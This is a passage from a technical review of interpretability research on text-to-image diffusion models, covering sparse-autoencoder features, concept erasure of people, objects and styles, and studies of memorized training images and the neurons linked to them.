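The researchers then used this layer to change a fact. Stable Diffusion drew Donald Trump for "President of the US", and they wanted it to draw Joe Biden. They replaced the layer's output matrix W′ with the matrix W that minimizes

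Σ‖Wk − v‖² + λ‖W − W′‖²

Here k is the vector that the matrix receives for the old phrase, v is the output that the original matrix gives for the new phrase, and the sum runs over all the pairs of phrases to be changed. The second term, weighted by λ, keeps W close to W′ so that other prompts still work. The solution takes less than a second to compute. After the edit, the pictures' CLIP similarity to the outdated fact fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and their similarity to the updated fact rose from 0.22 to 0.29. The same edit at other layers of the encoder had little effect.

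The edit changed only whom the phrase referred to. The image generator did not change, so it must already have been able to draw Biden. In this case the encoder supplied the identity, and the generator supplied at least a large part of the appearance.

Basu and colleagues (2024) found no single decisive layer in SDXL's two CLIP encoders or in DeepFloyd's T5. In SDXL, this may be because restoring a name in one encoder leaves it damaged in the other. An identity may therefore be harder to change at a single point in SDXL Turbo than in the older model.

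### Spider-Man and Donald Trump in CLIP

Several years before Goodfire's work, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that CLIP has neurons for particular people and characters. One responds to Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him and pictures of the word "spider". Others respond to Lady Gaga, to brands and to fictional worlds such as Star Wars. These neurons resemble one that neuroscientists described in a human brain in 2005, which responded to photographs of Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name.

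These are single neurons, which the researchers could interpret without an SAE. They examined 50 from the final convolutional layer and judged that 76% were interpretable and another 18% responded to several things. Superposition seems to be a smaller problem there than in the blocks of SDXL Turbo.

Few of these neurons would count as dedicated, however. The Spider-Man neuron also fires on photographs of real spiders. The researchers labeled about 650 images that activated the Donald Trump neuron to different degrees. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images were related to Trump. At lower strengths, the neuron also fires for people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence, so whether it counts as dedicated depends on the activation threshold.

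CLIP has no dedicated neuron for most of the people it can recognize. It represents them with combinations of neurons, such as the one for Pence, which includes the Trump neuron. OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, a summary of the research, adds that CLIP often recognizes photographs of San Francisco and sometimes identifies the neighborhood, though the researchers never found a San Francisco neuron.

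*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* reports that Trump was the only person with a neuron in every CLIP model examined. Which people get a neuron is partly random but seems to depend on how common they are in the data and how strongly people react to them. For places, frequency alone doesn't explain which ones get a neuron. Every model had one for Australia, but some had none for the United Kingdom and seemed to cover it with a neuron for Europe. The paper suggests that Australia is harder to group into a larger region. This resembles Goodfire's idea that a concept gets a feature if it is distinctive enough.

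All these neurons are in CLIP's image encoder, but Stable Diffusion and SDXL use its text encoder. Training pushes the two encoders to give matching outputs for a picture and its caption, so the text encoder must also distinguish Spider-Man from other heroes, at least in its output, though it needn't have one neuron dedicated to him.

### Sparse autoencoders on CLIP

Some image generators take as input a CLIP image embedding, the single vector CLIP computes for a picture. *Interpreting and Steering Features in Images* (Daujotas, 2024) trained an SAE on the embeddings of 1.4 million ImageNet photographs. To steer the generator Kandinsky 2.2, Daujotas changed a feature in a picture's embedding and generated a new picture from the result. He also added back the part of the embedding that the SAE had failed to reconstruct, because the pictures lost quality without it.

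The dictionary had 163,840 features, 128 times the length of the embedding. Only about 58,000 of them (35%) ever fired, leaving about 65% dead. Daujotas thinks the SAE may have had too little training for its size. A later dictionary for similar embeddings, half as large and trained on a more varied set of five million web images, had about 26% dead features.

To show what a feature does, he added it to a standard picture at 7.5 times its maximum strength. A person who checked 200 random examples judged that 88% clearly showed the intended change. The features he names include golden retrievers, the American robin, groups of three, and the borders of images. None of these represents a single entity, perhaps because of the training data. ImageNet's labels are kinds of thing, such as breeds of dog, so few of its photographs are likely to show "The Scream" or Buzz Lightyear. An SAE trained on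 it would be unlikely to learn features for them, even if CLIP represents both very well.

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE on the second-to-last layer of Stable Diffusion's text encoder, treating each token's vector as a separate example. To steer the output, they strengthened a feature in the encoded prompt and subtracted it from the negative encoding, a second input that the generator steers away from. They did not change the image generator.

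To label the features, they first ran captions from COCO, a dataset of captioned everyday photographs, and kept the features that fired on nouns, adjectives or adverbs, about 10% of the total. A vision-language model then compared pictures generated with and without steering and listed the differences. A random sample of the labels includes "bird", "desert", "neon", "cartoon character" and "elderly", all general concepts. COCO captions seldom contain proper names, so this filter would probably discard a feature that fires only on "Buzz Lightyear".

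Steering had a small measured effect. Steered pictures had an average CLIP similarity of 0.216 to their original prompts and 0.228 to the same prompts with the feature's label added, a statistically significant difference over 100 examples. But Olson and colleagues don't report how well the unsteered pictures matched the longer prompts, and adding a visual word might raise the score of any picture. Stable Diffusion 3.5, which combines three text encoders, was much harder to steer, and many of the features Olson and colleagues found in it had no clear meaning.

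Other SAEs on text encoders have narrower purposes. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses one to find directions for gender and profession. *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (2026) is more relevant to named entities because it removes named people by editing features at layer 9 of Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) uses prompts encoded by T5 and assigns each concept its own block of features by design. These blocks can be useful for editing, but they aren't evidence that T5 itself has dedicated features for those concepts.

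### Separating the encoder from the generator

Goodfire's steering with an empty prompt tests part of the question. The encoder can't identify anything from an empty prompt, so if "The Scream" still appears, the image generator must contain information about what it looks like.

The test doesn't show what activates the feature in ordinary use. The feature may fire only because the encoder has identified the painting and the first 24 cross-attention layers have passed on that information. In that case, the feature would translate the encoder's vector into instructions for drawing.

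In a related experiment, Basu and colleagues (2023) added noise to the entire encoded prompt and then copied in the activations of single U-Net layers from a clean run. Copying some of these layers brought the picture close to the original, even though the encoded prompt was now useless. But the clean run had a normal prompt, so the copied activations could already contain whatever the encoder had supplied. The experiment shows that the U-Net can finish a picture without the encoder once it has the information, but it does not show where the information came from.

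A stronger test would be to add some noise to a reproduction of "The Scream" and give it to SDXL Turbo with an empty prompt, as Kim and colleagues did with photographs of pets in an older model. With no title in the prompt, the feature could fire only if the generator recognized the painting from the picture. Munch's similar painting "Anxiety" would again be a useful comparison.

Researchers could also combine Goodfire's SAE with the method of *Diffusion Lens*. They would encode an artwork's title, take the vectors from successive layers of the encoder, and record the first layer at which the artwork's feature fires. SDXL Turbo has two encoders, so they would need to vary the layer in each one separately while keeping the other's input empty.

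| Prompt | Starting point | Question | What "yes" would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Pure noise, with the feature added | Does the painting appear? | The generator can draw it from the feature |
| Empty | A noisy reproduction of the painting | Does the feature fire? | The generator can recognize it without its name |
| Title, fully encoded | Pure noise | Does the feature fire? | The name activates the feature |
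| Title, encoded only by early layers | Pure noise | Does the feature fire? | The feature needs little work from the encoder |

If the feature did not fire on the noisy reproduction, the result would be harder to interpret than if it did, especially if the SAE's training data came only from pictures that SDXL Turbo generated from pure noise. Researchers could check whether the training data explains the failure by testing a feature for something common, such as dogs. If the dog feature fired on noisy photographs of dogs, but the feature for "The Scream" fired only on the title and never on the painting, then the "Scream" feature would represent the painting's name as much as the painting.

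## Removing a person or object by suppressing its features

If one feature is dedicated to Buzz Lightyear, suppressing it should remove him from the picture even when the prompt names him. Other toy astronauts should still appear when a prompt asks for them. This matters because a crude edit could also remove Buzz by damaging everything that looks like a toy.

Most experiments of this kind have a practical aim, such as stopping a company's image generator from drawing a private person, a copyrighted character or nudity. Researchers call this unlearning or concept erasure. Some also suppress neurons tied to memorized images for similar reasons. Researchers look for the features and suppression strength that work best, so they may suppress many more features than matter.

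### Eight people in Stable Diffusion 1.4

The closest test to the Buzz Lightyear case uses people. *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* describes how researchers removed eight celebrities, among them Elon Musk, Barack Obama and Scarlett Johansson, one at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained an SAE on layer 9 of the text encoder, using 4,000 prompts about 100 celebrities. For each target, they compared the prompts that name the person with all the others and gave every feature a score:

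score = (m₁ − λm₀) / (s₁ + s₀ + ε)

Here m₁ and s₁ are the average and standard deviation of the feature's strength on prompts that name the person, and m₀ and s₀ are the same quantities for the other prompts. The weight λ sets the penalty for firing on other people, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The researchers set λ to 0.1 and used the 48 highest-scoring features for each person.

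They used these features to build a direction from the average for the other prompts to the average for the person's prompts. When a new prompt lies further along this direction than the other prompts' average, the edit moves it back to that average. For example, if the other prompts average 1, the edit moves an "Elon Musk" prompt from 5 to 1 and leaves a prompt about Bill Gates at 0.5 where it is.

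The researchers then generated pictures of each target, of four neighbors per target (for Obama, these were Biden, Trump, Modi and Lincoln) and of generic subjects such as a businessman. The edit reduced the CLIP match between picture and prompt by 31% for the targets and by 1% for the rest. They also used ArcFace, a face-recognition model, to compare each face with the one the unedited model generated from the same prompt and starting noise. The average similarity was 0.16 for the targets and 0.76 for their neighbors.

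These results are good, but the face scores come from only 38 pictures of targets and 56 of neighbors, and they leave out the 21% of target pictures in which the detector found no face. Stable Diffusion 1.4 also draws some of these people inconsistently, even without any edit. The similarity between unedited pictures of the same person from different prompts ranged from about 0.15 to 0.66, so for a person at the bottom of that range, there was little consistent identity to remove.

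The four neighbors tested also did not include a hard case, Michelle Obama. In the text encoder, she is the closest of the 100 celebrities to Barack Obama, with a similarity of 0.57, compared with 0.39 for Joe Biden. Because she shares his surname, testing her would be a good check on whether the edit removes Barack Obama or the word "Obama".

Some evidence suggests that the edit removes a person even when the prompt describes them only indirectly. "CEO of Tesla" moved a prompt 63% as far along the Elon Musk direction as his name did, and a reference to founding SpaceX moved it 55% as far. The edit also removed Musk from a picture whose prompt called him only the CEO of Tesla.

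Many of the 48 features suppressed for one person may do nothing. In a test on Musk alone, suppressing 30 features had almost no effect, while suppressing 48 had a strong one. One possible reason is that the formula can give the highest scores to features that respond equally to everyone, and these add nothing to a direction made up of differences. In an invented example with λ = 0.1, a feature that fires at 5 on every prompt, whoever it names, with a standard deviation of 0.1, scores (5 − 0.5)/0.2 = 22.5. A feature that fires at 2 on prompts about Musk and at 0 on the others, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0, scores only 4.

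Raising λ to 1 cuts the constant feature's score to 0. With that setting, suppressing 20 features removed Musk, but suppressing 10 did not. His identity therefore seems to depend on at most 20 of this SAE's features, and possibly far fewer. Suppressing them one at a time would show whether a single feature accounts for most of the effect.

Successful removal doesn't require an SAE. Applying the same kind of edit directly to the encoder's activations reduced the targets' CLIP match by 40%, slightly more than the 39% reduction with the SAE. But the SAE edit changed the neighbors less, and their faces kept a similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.72 without the SAE. This is consistent with the idea that SAE features separate people better than raw activations do, but it falls far short of showing that each person has a single feature.

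The edit also changes only the text encoder. The image generator can presumably still draw Musk, just as it could draw Biden before Basu and colleagues changed which president the encoder supplied. To test features like Goodfire's, researchers have to suppress them in the generator.

### One feature per style, up to 30 per object

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, did this for general concepts. They used UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 kinds of object in 50 artistic styles, and a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained further on those objects and styles. They trained one SAE on a block in the up path that affects objects and another on the block after it, which affects style. Each dictionary has 20,480 features. Their score for a feature is

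score = a₁/A₁ − a₀/A₀

where a₁ is the feature's average strength on pictures of the concept and A₁ is the sum of these averages over all features. The quantities a₀ and A₀ are the same for the other pictures. The formula has the same form as the one in RIEBench, but it compares sets of pictures rather than two regions.

Suppose the averages of all features add up to 20 on both the cat pictures and the other pictures. A "whiskers" feature averages 1.2 on cats and 0.2 elsewhere, so it scores 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05. A "fur" feature averages 2.0 on cats and 1.8 elsewhere, so it scores 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01. The fur feature is stronger on cats, but the whiskers feature ranks higher because it is more distinctive. The scores also depend on what the other pictures show. A feature for cats of all sizes, including lions, would score very well here because none of the other 19 objects is a lion.

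Cywiński and Deja calculate the scores separately for each denoising step, so the selected features can change during a run. They multiply the features' strengths by a negative number wherever the features are unusually active. Suppressing one feature at a time was always enough to remove a style. A classifier no longer recognized the style in 95.8% of the pictures that should have had it, but still recognized 99.1% of the other styles and 99.4% of the objects. When they removed 49 of the 50 styles at once, the remaining style still appeared in about 97% of pictures.

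Objects were harder to remove. On average, the method removed them from 78.8% of pictures and left 95.5% of the other objects recognizable. The best number of features to suppress was chosen separately for each object and ranged from one for cats to 30 for trees and waterfalls, with a median of 20. The table gives some examples.

| Object removed | Features suppressed | Pictures in which the classifier still recognizes it | Other objects badly affected (share still recognized) |
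|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0.6% | Dogs (0%), rabbits (3%) |
| Dogs | 2 | 0% | Cats (4%) |
| Fishes | 2 | 3% | Rabbits (5%), frogs (11%) |
| Flame | 3 | 13% | None |
| Rabbits | 4 | 0.2% | Cats (0%), fishes (13%), frogs (51%) |
| Humans | 25 | 91% | None |
| Waterfalls | 30 | 6% | None |

Suppressing a single feature removes cats almost completely, but it removes dogs just as completely, and most rabbits. Cywiński and Deja traced the overlap between cats and dogs to the first ten of 100 denoising steps, in which their method selects the same feature for both animals. That feature is active on the animals' heads and seems too broad to represent cats specifically, whereas Goodfire's dictionary splits a cat's head over several features.

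The average retention score hides most of this damage. The classifier still recognized 87.5% of the non-cat pictures when dogs and rabbits were almost gone, because the other 17 kinds of object were fine. A similar average after removing Buzz Lightyear could be excellent even if every other toy astronaut had disappeared.

The negative multiplier is another problem with reading these results as a causal test. Cywiński and Deja tried many settings on cats, dogs and towers. With 20 features and a multiplier of −15, the object disappeared from 96% of pictures. With the same 20 features only switched off (a multiplier of 0), it disappeared from 9%, the best result from switching off any number of features up to 30. The generator can evidently draw a cat without the features most distinctive of cats, probably because other features and later blocks contribute enough to produce one. Pushing the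 features below zero therefore shows that they can control whether a cat appears, but not that they are necessary for drawing one. The edit in *Counterfactual Feature Steering* avoids this problem because it stops at the average of the other prompts.

The style features come closer to being dedicated to a single style. Strengthening them while the prompt was empty produced pictures in the right style in all five examples that Cywiński and Deja show, including one in Picasso's style.

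However, the benchmark makes styles easy to remove, because the generator had extra training on all of them and the SAE was trained on them equally often. When Cywiński and Deja trained an SAE on only half of the styles, it could remove those in 99.8% of pictures but the unseen ones in only 51%. A style may therefore get its own feature because the SAE's training data contain many pictures in that style, which may also explain "The Scream".

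People seem to be harder to remove than styles. When *Counterfactual Feature Steering* applied SAeUron at full strength to its eight celebrities, the CLIP match fell by 45% for the targets but also by 26% for the other prompts. ArcFace could no longer find a face in many of the pictures of targets.

### The smallest set that is enough

Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, tried to find how few features an object needs, using SDXL Turbo and the SAEs of Surkov and colleagues. The method starts with 25 pictures of each of the 20 UnlearnCanvas objects. A segmentation model marks the object in each picture, and the method ranks the features with SAeUron's score, calculated only inside the marked areas so that the background doesn't count. It then trains small classifiers to tell patches inside the object from patches outside it, and looks for

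k = the smallest number for which accuracy(top k features) ≥ 0.95 × accuracy(all features)

The method uses at most 64 features and halves the search range at each step instead of trying every value. It then chooses the weakest edit after which a separate classifier labels at most 5% of the object's patches as the object, which doesn't require generating more pictures. The process needs about 9,000 times less computation than SAeUron's search, so it would be practical for hundreds of characters, logos and paintings.

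The criterion can be met too soon for small objects. If an object covers 8% of the patches, a classifier that labels every patch "outside" is 92% accurate. If all the features together reach 96%, the target is 91.2%, so a single useless feature would meet it. Averaging the accuracy on patches inside the object with the accuracy on patches outside it would avoid this.

Baker doesn't report how many features each object needed. For frogs, rabbits and waterfalls, though, four ways of choosing features matched to three decimal places on both the score for removing the object and the score for adding it, so they almost certainly chose the same features. They would have chosen one, two or five, because one of the four never uses more than eight features and another tries only 1, 2, 5, 10 and so on. A single feature is the most likely, since different methods would seldom agree on several.

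Removing waterfalls required suppressing 30 features in Cywiński and Deja's experiment and at most five here. The number of features required for a given concept therefore depends on the generator, the block, the SAE and how the features are chosen.

To score a removal, Baker averages the share of target pictures that lose the object and the share of other pictures that keep theirs. An edit that does nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. At the best edit strength found by search, frogs and waterfalls scored 1.000, and rabbits 0.999. Cats scored 0.995, which is possible only if removing cats left the dogs in place. Humans scored 0.51, so removing them barely worked, but choosing features with SAeUron's method raised the score to 0.87.

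Baker also tested whether adding the same features produces the object, which few removal studies do. The edit adds them where another object stands, such as a bear, and a classifier scores the picture for all 20 objects before and after. The measure is the average change in the target's score divided by the average change in the other scores. It was 2.7 for waterfalls but only 1.0 for frogs and 0.9 for rabbits. Adding the rabbit features therefore changed the rabbit score less than it changed the scores of other objects, even though suppressing them removed rabbits almost perfectly. A feature can pass the removal test and still fail to produce the thing it removes. (The ratio is a rough measure, since it counts a fall in the target's score in the same way as a rise.)

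Baker worked mainly with down.2.1 because it gave the best results in preliminary experiments on the four blocks with available SAEs. The table shows averages over the 20 objects.

| Block | Removal score (0.5 means no effect) | Addition ratio (1 means no selective effect) |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 0.91 | 2.6 |
| mid.0 | 0.71 | 0.8 |
| up.0.0 | 0.85 | 1.3 |
| up.0.1 | 0.76 | 1.4 |

With SAeUron's method of choosing features, up.0.0 nearly catches up with down.2.1 on removal, scoring 0.94 compared with 0.96. On addition, down.2.1 has a much clearer lead. This agrees with the Snoopy result of Basu and colleagues. On RIEBench, up.0.0 did better at changing objects, but the benchmark's paired pictures often share a layout, while turning a bear into a waterfall usually changes it.

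Since down.2.1 has features that can remove or add whole objects, it is a sensible place to look for one that can remove or add a painting or a toy.

### Training one feature to represent each concept

Instead of searching for the right set of features, researchers can train an SAE to put each concept into one. Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *SAEmnesia*, did this to avoid feature splitting, which makes removal expensive and increases the risk of damaging related concepts. They started with an ordinary SAE on Stable Diffusion 1.5, used SAeUron's score to find the best feature for each of the 70 UnlearnCanvas objects and styles, and assigned the concept to that feature. They then continued training with labels taken from the prompts. For each labeled concept in a picture, the loss includes the term

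−log σ(v)

where v is the assigned feature's value before TopK and σ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The term is 0.69 when v is 0 and 0.05 when v is 3, so training pushes the "cat" feature to fire strongly whenever the prompt mentions a cat.

The highest feature score for flowers rose from 0.017 to 0.040 after this training. Using one feature per object, Cassano and colleagues removed objects from 94.7% of pictures and kept 91.4% of the other objects recognizable. They needed to test only seven strengths per object, while SAeUron's search covers 210 combinations of strength and number of features.

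SAEmnesia reports that SAeUron, rerun with its public code, scored 87.2% on removal and 85.6% on preserving other objects. Cywiński and Deja had originally reported 78.8% and 95.5%, so the two runs of SAeUron differ by about as much as SAEmnesia differs from either. Compared with the original figures, using labels makes removal much better, but the other objects are preserved somewhat less well.

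Training with labels created the link between "cat" and one feature, so the result can't show whether image generators already have dedicated features. It does show that suppressing a single direction can be enough to remove a concept. The loss has no term that directly penalizes the "cat" feature for firing on dogs. In the main version of SAEmnesia, the same feature was the most active one for both animals at ten denoising steps, exactly as in SAeUron. A penalty on correlated features applies only between objects and styles, and Cassano and colleagues suggest extending it to similar objects.

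Suppressing one feature was not always enough. On a standard set of prompts, suppressing one feature for nudity left 47 detections, and suppressing two left nine. SAeUron left 18 using 205 features. On SDXL Turbo, the method removed objects from 64% of pictures but kept only 45% of the others recognizable. Cassano and colleagues attribute this partly to classifiers trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5. But Baker found that the benchmark's object classifier was still right on 91% of a sample of SDXL Turbo pictures, so most of the damage is probably real.

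*A Single Neuron Works* (He, Weng and colleagues, 2025) applies an SAE to the encoded prompt, according to Baker. The "neuron" in its title is therefore one feature in the SAE's dictionary, not one of the image generator's own neurons. Cassano and colleagues also use "neuron" in this sense. Removing a concept through one such feature seems to be the opposite of feature splitting, and it is a useful result, but it concerns what the prompt specifies. It doesn't contradict the evidence that the generator's own neurons respond to several unrelated things, or show that the generator has one feature for each entity.

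### Protecting the other features

All these edits damage other concepts that share the suppressed features. In *PEAK*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to limit this damage both when choosing features and when suppressing them.

They write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, and score each feature separately on each set:

score = average strength × share of denoising steps at which the feature is among the strongest

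The method selects a feature only if its score is above a high threshold on the prompts with the concept and at or below the corresponding threshold on the prompts without it. A feature for a background that appears in both sets fails the second condition, however strong it is. When the concept is a cat, a head feature shared by cats and dogs would pass if the second set of prompts left out the cat, but fail if it replaced the cat with a dog.

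Jiang and colleagues then retrain the generator to weaken the selected features while keeping all the others close to their values in the original model. SAeUron doesn't constrain the other features this way, and according to Jiang and colleagues, neither does *A Single Neuron Works*. Because the retraining changes the generator's weights, users can't undo it by removing the SAE.

In their test on nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4, detections fell from 582 to 6. Pictures matched ordinary captions almost as well as before, with a CLIP score of 26.5 compared with 26.6. An earlier method, STEREO, also reached six detections, but its CLIP score was 25.2 and its pictures changed more overall. Protecting the other features therefore seems to help, although the two methods differ in many other ways.

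Ordinary captions are a weak test of collateral damage because they seldom mention concepts similar to the removed one. The SAeUron results for cats and dogs show that removal damages those similar concepts. A model can also retain traces of the removed concept, which unusual prompts may bring back.

For "The Scream", each pair could use the same gallery wall, once with that painting and once with another by Munch, such as "Anxiety". Features for a red sky, a railing or Munch's brushwork would be strong on both sets, so the method would not suppress them. If the method found no features specific to "The Scream", or if suppressing those it found left the painting intact, that would be good evidence that the generator builds it from more general parts.

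## Memorised images and the neurons linked to them

When SDXL Turbo draws "The Scream", it may be using what it has learned about how the painting looks, or reproducing one photograph of it from the training data. Only the second is memorisation, which means producing a particular training image almost exactly. Some researchers have traced memorised images to a few neurons, or even to one, which seems very similar to a dedicated feature.

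### Recognizing, redrawing and copying

A model can connect the title "The Scream" with the painting without copying any of it. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025), in *The Persistence of Cultural Memory*, gave five image generators the titles of 767 well-known works, such as paintings, album covers and films, and generated ten pictures per title. For works with one standard image, they compared each picture with that image. They counted a picture as evoking the work if its CLIP similarity to the standard image was above 0.7. To measure reuse, they split each image into 16 patches and used DINOv3, a vision model sensitive to local detail, to count how many generated patches closely matched a patch of the standard image.

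Neither score shows whether the model copied a training image, because the comparison is with the painting itself. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, measured the distance between the pixels of a generated picture and those of a training image:

distance = √(Σ(a − b)² / d)

Here a and b are corresponding pixel values in the two images, scaled from 0 to 1, and d is the number of values. The researchers counted an image as a copy if the distance was 0.15 or less.

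| Question | Test | Example that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model connect the title with the painting? | CLIP similarity to the painting above 0.7 | Any picture that clearly evokes it |
| Does the model draw its own version? | CLIP similarity above 0.7, but few matching patches | The same figure and sky in a new arrangement |
| Does the model copy a training image? | Pixel distance of at most 0.15 from one training image | One particular photograph, with its crop and glare |

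For works with one standard image, 57% of SDXL's pictures evoked the work, and for the works it recognized, about 25% of the patches matched the original. FLUX.1 [schnell] evoked the work less often (40%) and reused less of the original (11%). The recognition test agreed with human raters on 91% of 1,000 image pairs. The reuse score correlated well with their ratings overall (0.71), but only weakly for pictures with a medium amount of reuse (0.35), which people would also find hard to classify as versions or copies.

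The copying test is hard to apply to paintings. Good photographs of "The Scream" all look nearly the same, so if a model had learned the painting perfectly, its output would closely match many training images. Nasr and colleagues allow for this by also counting how many training images lie within a small distance of the copied one. A low count means the model has memorized something rare. For "The Scream" the count would be high, and only accidental details, such as a reflection, a strip of frame or a watermark, could show that the model had copied one particular photograph.

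### Searching for copies

Nasr and colleagues looked for copies of training images in the output of Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was trained on 160 million images. They used CLIP to find near-duplicates in the training data and selected the 350,000 most duplicated images. They then generated 500 pictures from each image's caption, 175 million in total. Pictures generated from different noise normally differ, so if at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, the researchers suspected a copy and compared the pictures with the training image. Plain gray backgrounds caused false matches, so they split each picture into 16 tiles, measured the distance between tiles in the same position, and used the largest distance.

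The researchers found 94 images within the 0.15 limit, then checked the 1,000 most likely candidates by eye, which raised their reported total to 109. That is about three copies per 10,000 captions, even though they had chosen the captions most likely to produce copies. Of the copied images, 58% were photographs of a recognizable person, 17% showed products for sale, and 14% were logos or posters.

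Two of their prompts show the difference between depicting a well-known person and reproducing a memorized photograph. "Ann Graham Lotz", the name of an American evangelist, returned her Wikipedia portrait almost exactly, at a distance of 0.03. "A Photograph of Barack Obama" returned a recognizable picture of Obama that was more than 0.3 away from every training image. This is probably because the training data contain many different photographs of Obama but mostly the same one of Lotz.

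Duplication makes copying much more likely, but a model can also copy an image that appears only once in its training data. Most of the copied images had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data, which is still only about one image in a million. This probably overstates how many duplicates a copy needs, because the search started from duplicated images. When the researchers tried the 10,000 most unusual images in Stable Diffusion's training data, they found no copies. Imagen, a larger model from Google, reproduced 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated training images and three of the 500 most unusual ones, each of which occurred only once. In small models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, removing near-duplicates reduced the number of copied images from 1,280 to 986.

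### Captions as keys

Captions help explain why a model copies some duplicated images and not others. In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on small datasets in which some images appeared several times. More repeats led to more copying when every repeat had the same caption, but to less copying when the repeats had different machine-written captions.

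Somepalli and colleagues found about 50 groups of at least 250 nearly identical images in part of Stable Diffusion 1.4's training data. The model closely copied images only from groups whose captions were also similar. They compare a specific caption to a key that retrieves one item from memory, and an image with many captions has no single key.

Whether a model evokes a famous work also depends partly on the exact wording of the title. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic replaced one word in each title with a synonym, such as changing "The Scream" to "The Shriek". All five models then evoked the works less often, and the images that still evoked them reused less of the original.

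Copying also happens with ordinary prompts. Somepalli and colleagues generated pictures from 100,000 real users' prompts and compared them with about 400 million training images, using SSCD, a network trained to detect copied images. About 1.2% of the generated pictures scored above 0.5, which suggests at least a partial copy. The true rate could be higher, because they searched only about 40% of the training data, or lower, because simple textures gave some false matches. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.1 had removed many duplicates before training it.

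Online photographs of "The Scream" probably vary in crop and color, and have different captions in museum catalogs, news stories and jokes. A shop's photograph of a rug may appear a hundred times with exactly the same caption. If Somepalli and colleagues are right, a model is more likely to copy the rug than the painting, even though far fewer people would recognize the rug.

### A few neurons per image

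Most later work uses a list of 500 prompts that make Stable Diffusion 1.4 copy its training data. The list comes from *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023), which also describes "template" copies that reproduce most of a training image but vary in places. The prompts include advertisements for phone cases, where the model can keep the layout and change the pattern.

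Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, used these prompts to look for the neurons behind each copy. They searched the layers that compute the value vectors for cross-attention, in the down path and the bottleneck. Their method, NeMo, has three steps:

1. It compares each neuron's activation on the memorized prompt with its activations on ordinary prompts, z = (a − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation on ordinary prompts.
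2. It switches off neurons with extreme values of z, starting with a cut-off of 5 and lowering it until the model no longer takes nearly the same first denoising step from different starting noise. If necessary, it also switches off the most active neurons in each layer.
3. It switches the neurons back on one at a time and keeps only those whose return would restore the copying.

Exact copies were linked to a median of four neurons. Two-thirds of the prompts that produced them involved five or fewer, and 28 involved only one. Switching off the selected neurons reduced the typical SSCD similarity to the training image from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off the same number of random neurons reduced it only to 0.80. With the selected neurons off, the pictures still matched their prompts about as well as before. Template copies were linked to more neurons, with a median of 21, and about a third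 involved 50 or more.

A neuron isn't necessarily dedicated to an image just because switching it off stops the model from copying that image. In the first of these layers, neuron 25 is associated with pictures of people and neuron 221 with podcast covers, and together they account for 17% of the prompts that give exact copies. Neuron 221 helps copy several different covers, so its activation, a single number, can't specify which cover to draw, and the rest of that information must come from elsewhere in the network. Hintersdorf and colleagues accept this, saying that the neurons trigger the copying and that other layers, such as the convolutional and fully connected ones, carry it out.

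Value vectors depend only on the encoded prompt, so these neurons can respond to a caption but not to the image it belongs to.

### Bringing the copies back

If the neurons only connect a caption to an image, the image should still be available by another route. All five members of the NeMo team helped to test this a year later. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Finding DoRI*, first switched off the neurons that NeMo had found for an image. They then searched for a different encoded prompt, y, that would bring the image back, by repeating the update

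y ← y − η∇L(x, ε, y, t)

Here x is the memorised image, L is the usual training loss for predicting the noise ε at step t, and η sets the size of each update. Each of the 50 updates uses newly drawn values of ε and t. The search changes only the encoded prompt, and the result needn't correspond to any sentence.

An encoded prompt contains tens of thousands of numbers, so the search might simply write the image into them. To test this, Kowalczuk and colleagues ran the same search on training images that the model had not memorized. The average SSCD similarity rose from 0.17 to 0.48, but none of these images reached 0.7, the threshold they use for a copy. Reliably reproducing an arbitrary image took more than 500 updates. This control makes the results for memorized images convincing. The table shows the share of images that the model copied in at least one of ten attempts.

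| Images and model | With the original caption | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Images not memorized, original model | 0% | 0% |
| Memorized images, NeMo's neurons off | 20% | 99% |
| Memorized images, weights removed with Wanda | 0% | 72% |

Wanda, another pruning method, removes the 1% of weights in certain fully connected layers that have the largest effect on the memorized prompt. Removing 10% prevented the search from recovering the images but badly damaged the model's other images. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, the search recovered all the images after NeMo and 53% after Wanda.

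NeMo's finding that a few neurons can control whether a caption triggers a copy therefore still holds, but there is no longer good reason to think those neurons store the image itself.

Kowalczuk and colleagues go further and argue that memorization isn't local. For one memorized image, they started the search from 100 random encodings. All 100 ended up producing the image but remained far apart. The activations they caused differed about as much as those for 100 prompts about different images, and NeMo and Wanda often selected different neurons or weights for each encoding.

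This is good evidence that there are many ways to trigger a copy, but weaker evidence about where the image is stored, because different encodings naturally produce different value vectors. Kowalczuk and colleagues found similar differences in the other layers, but measured them only at the first denoising step. The 100 routes could converge later, in a part of the network that neither method prunes.

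Their remedy doesn't settle the question either. They retrained the whole model to produce similar but different pictures in response to the encodings they had found. After five rounds, the search could recover only 2% of the memorized images, and overall picture quality had improved slightly. But retraining every weight would overwrite an image whether it was stored in one place or many. They couldn't get the same result with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. This suggests wider storage but could have other causes.

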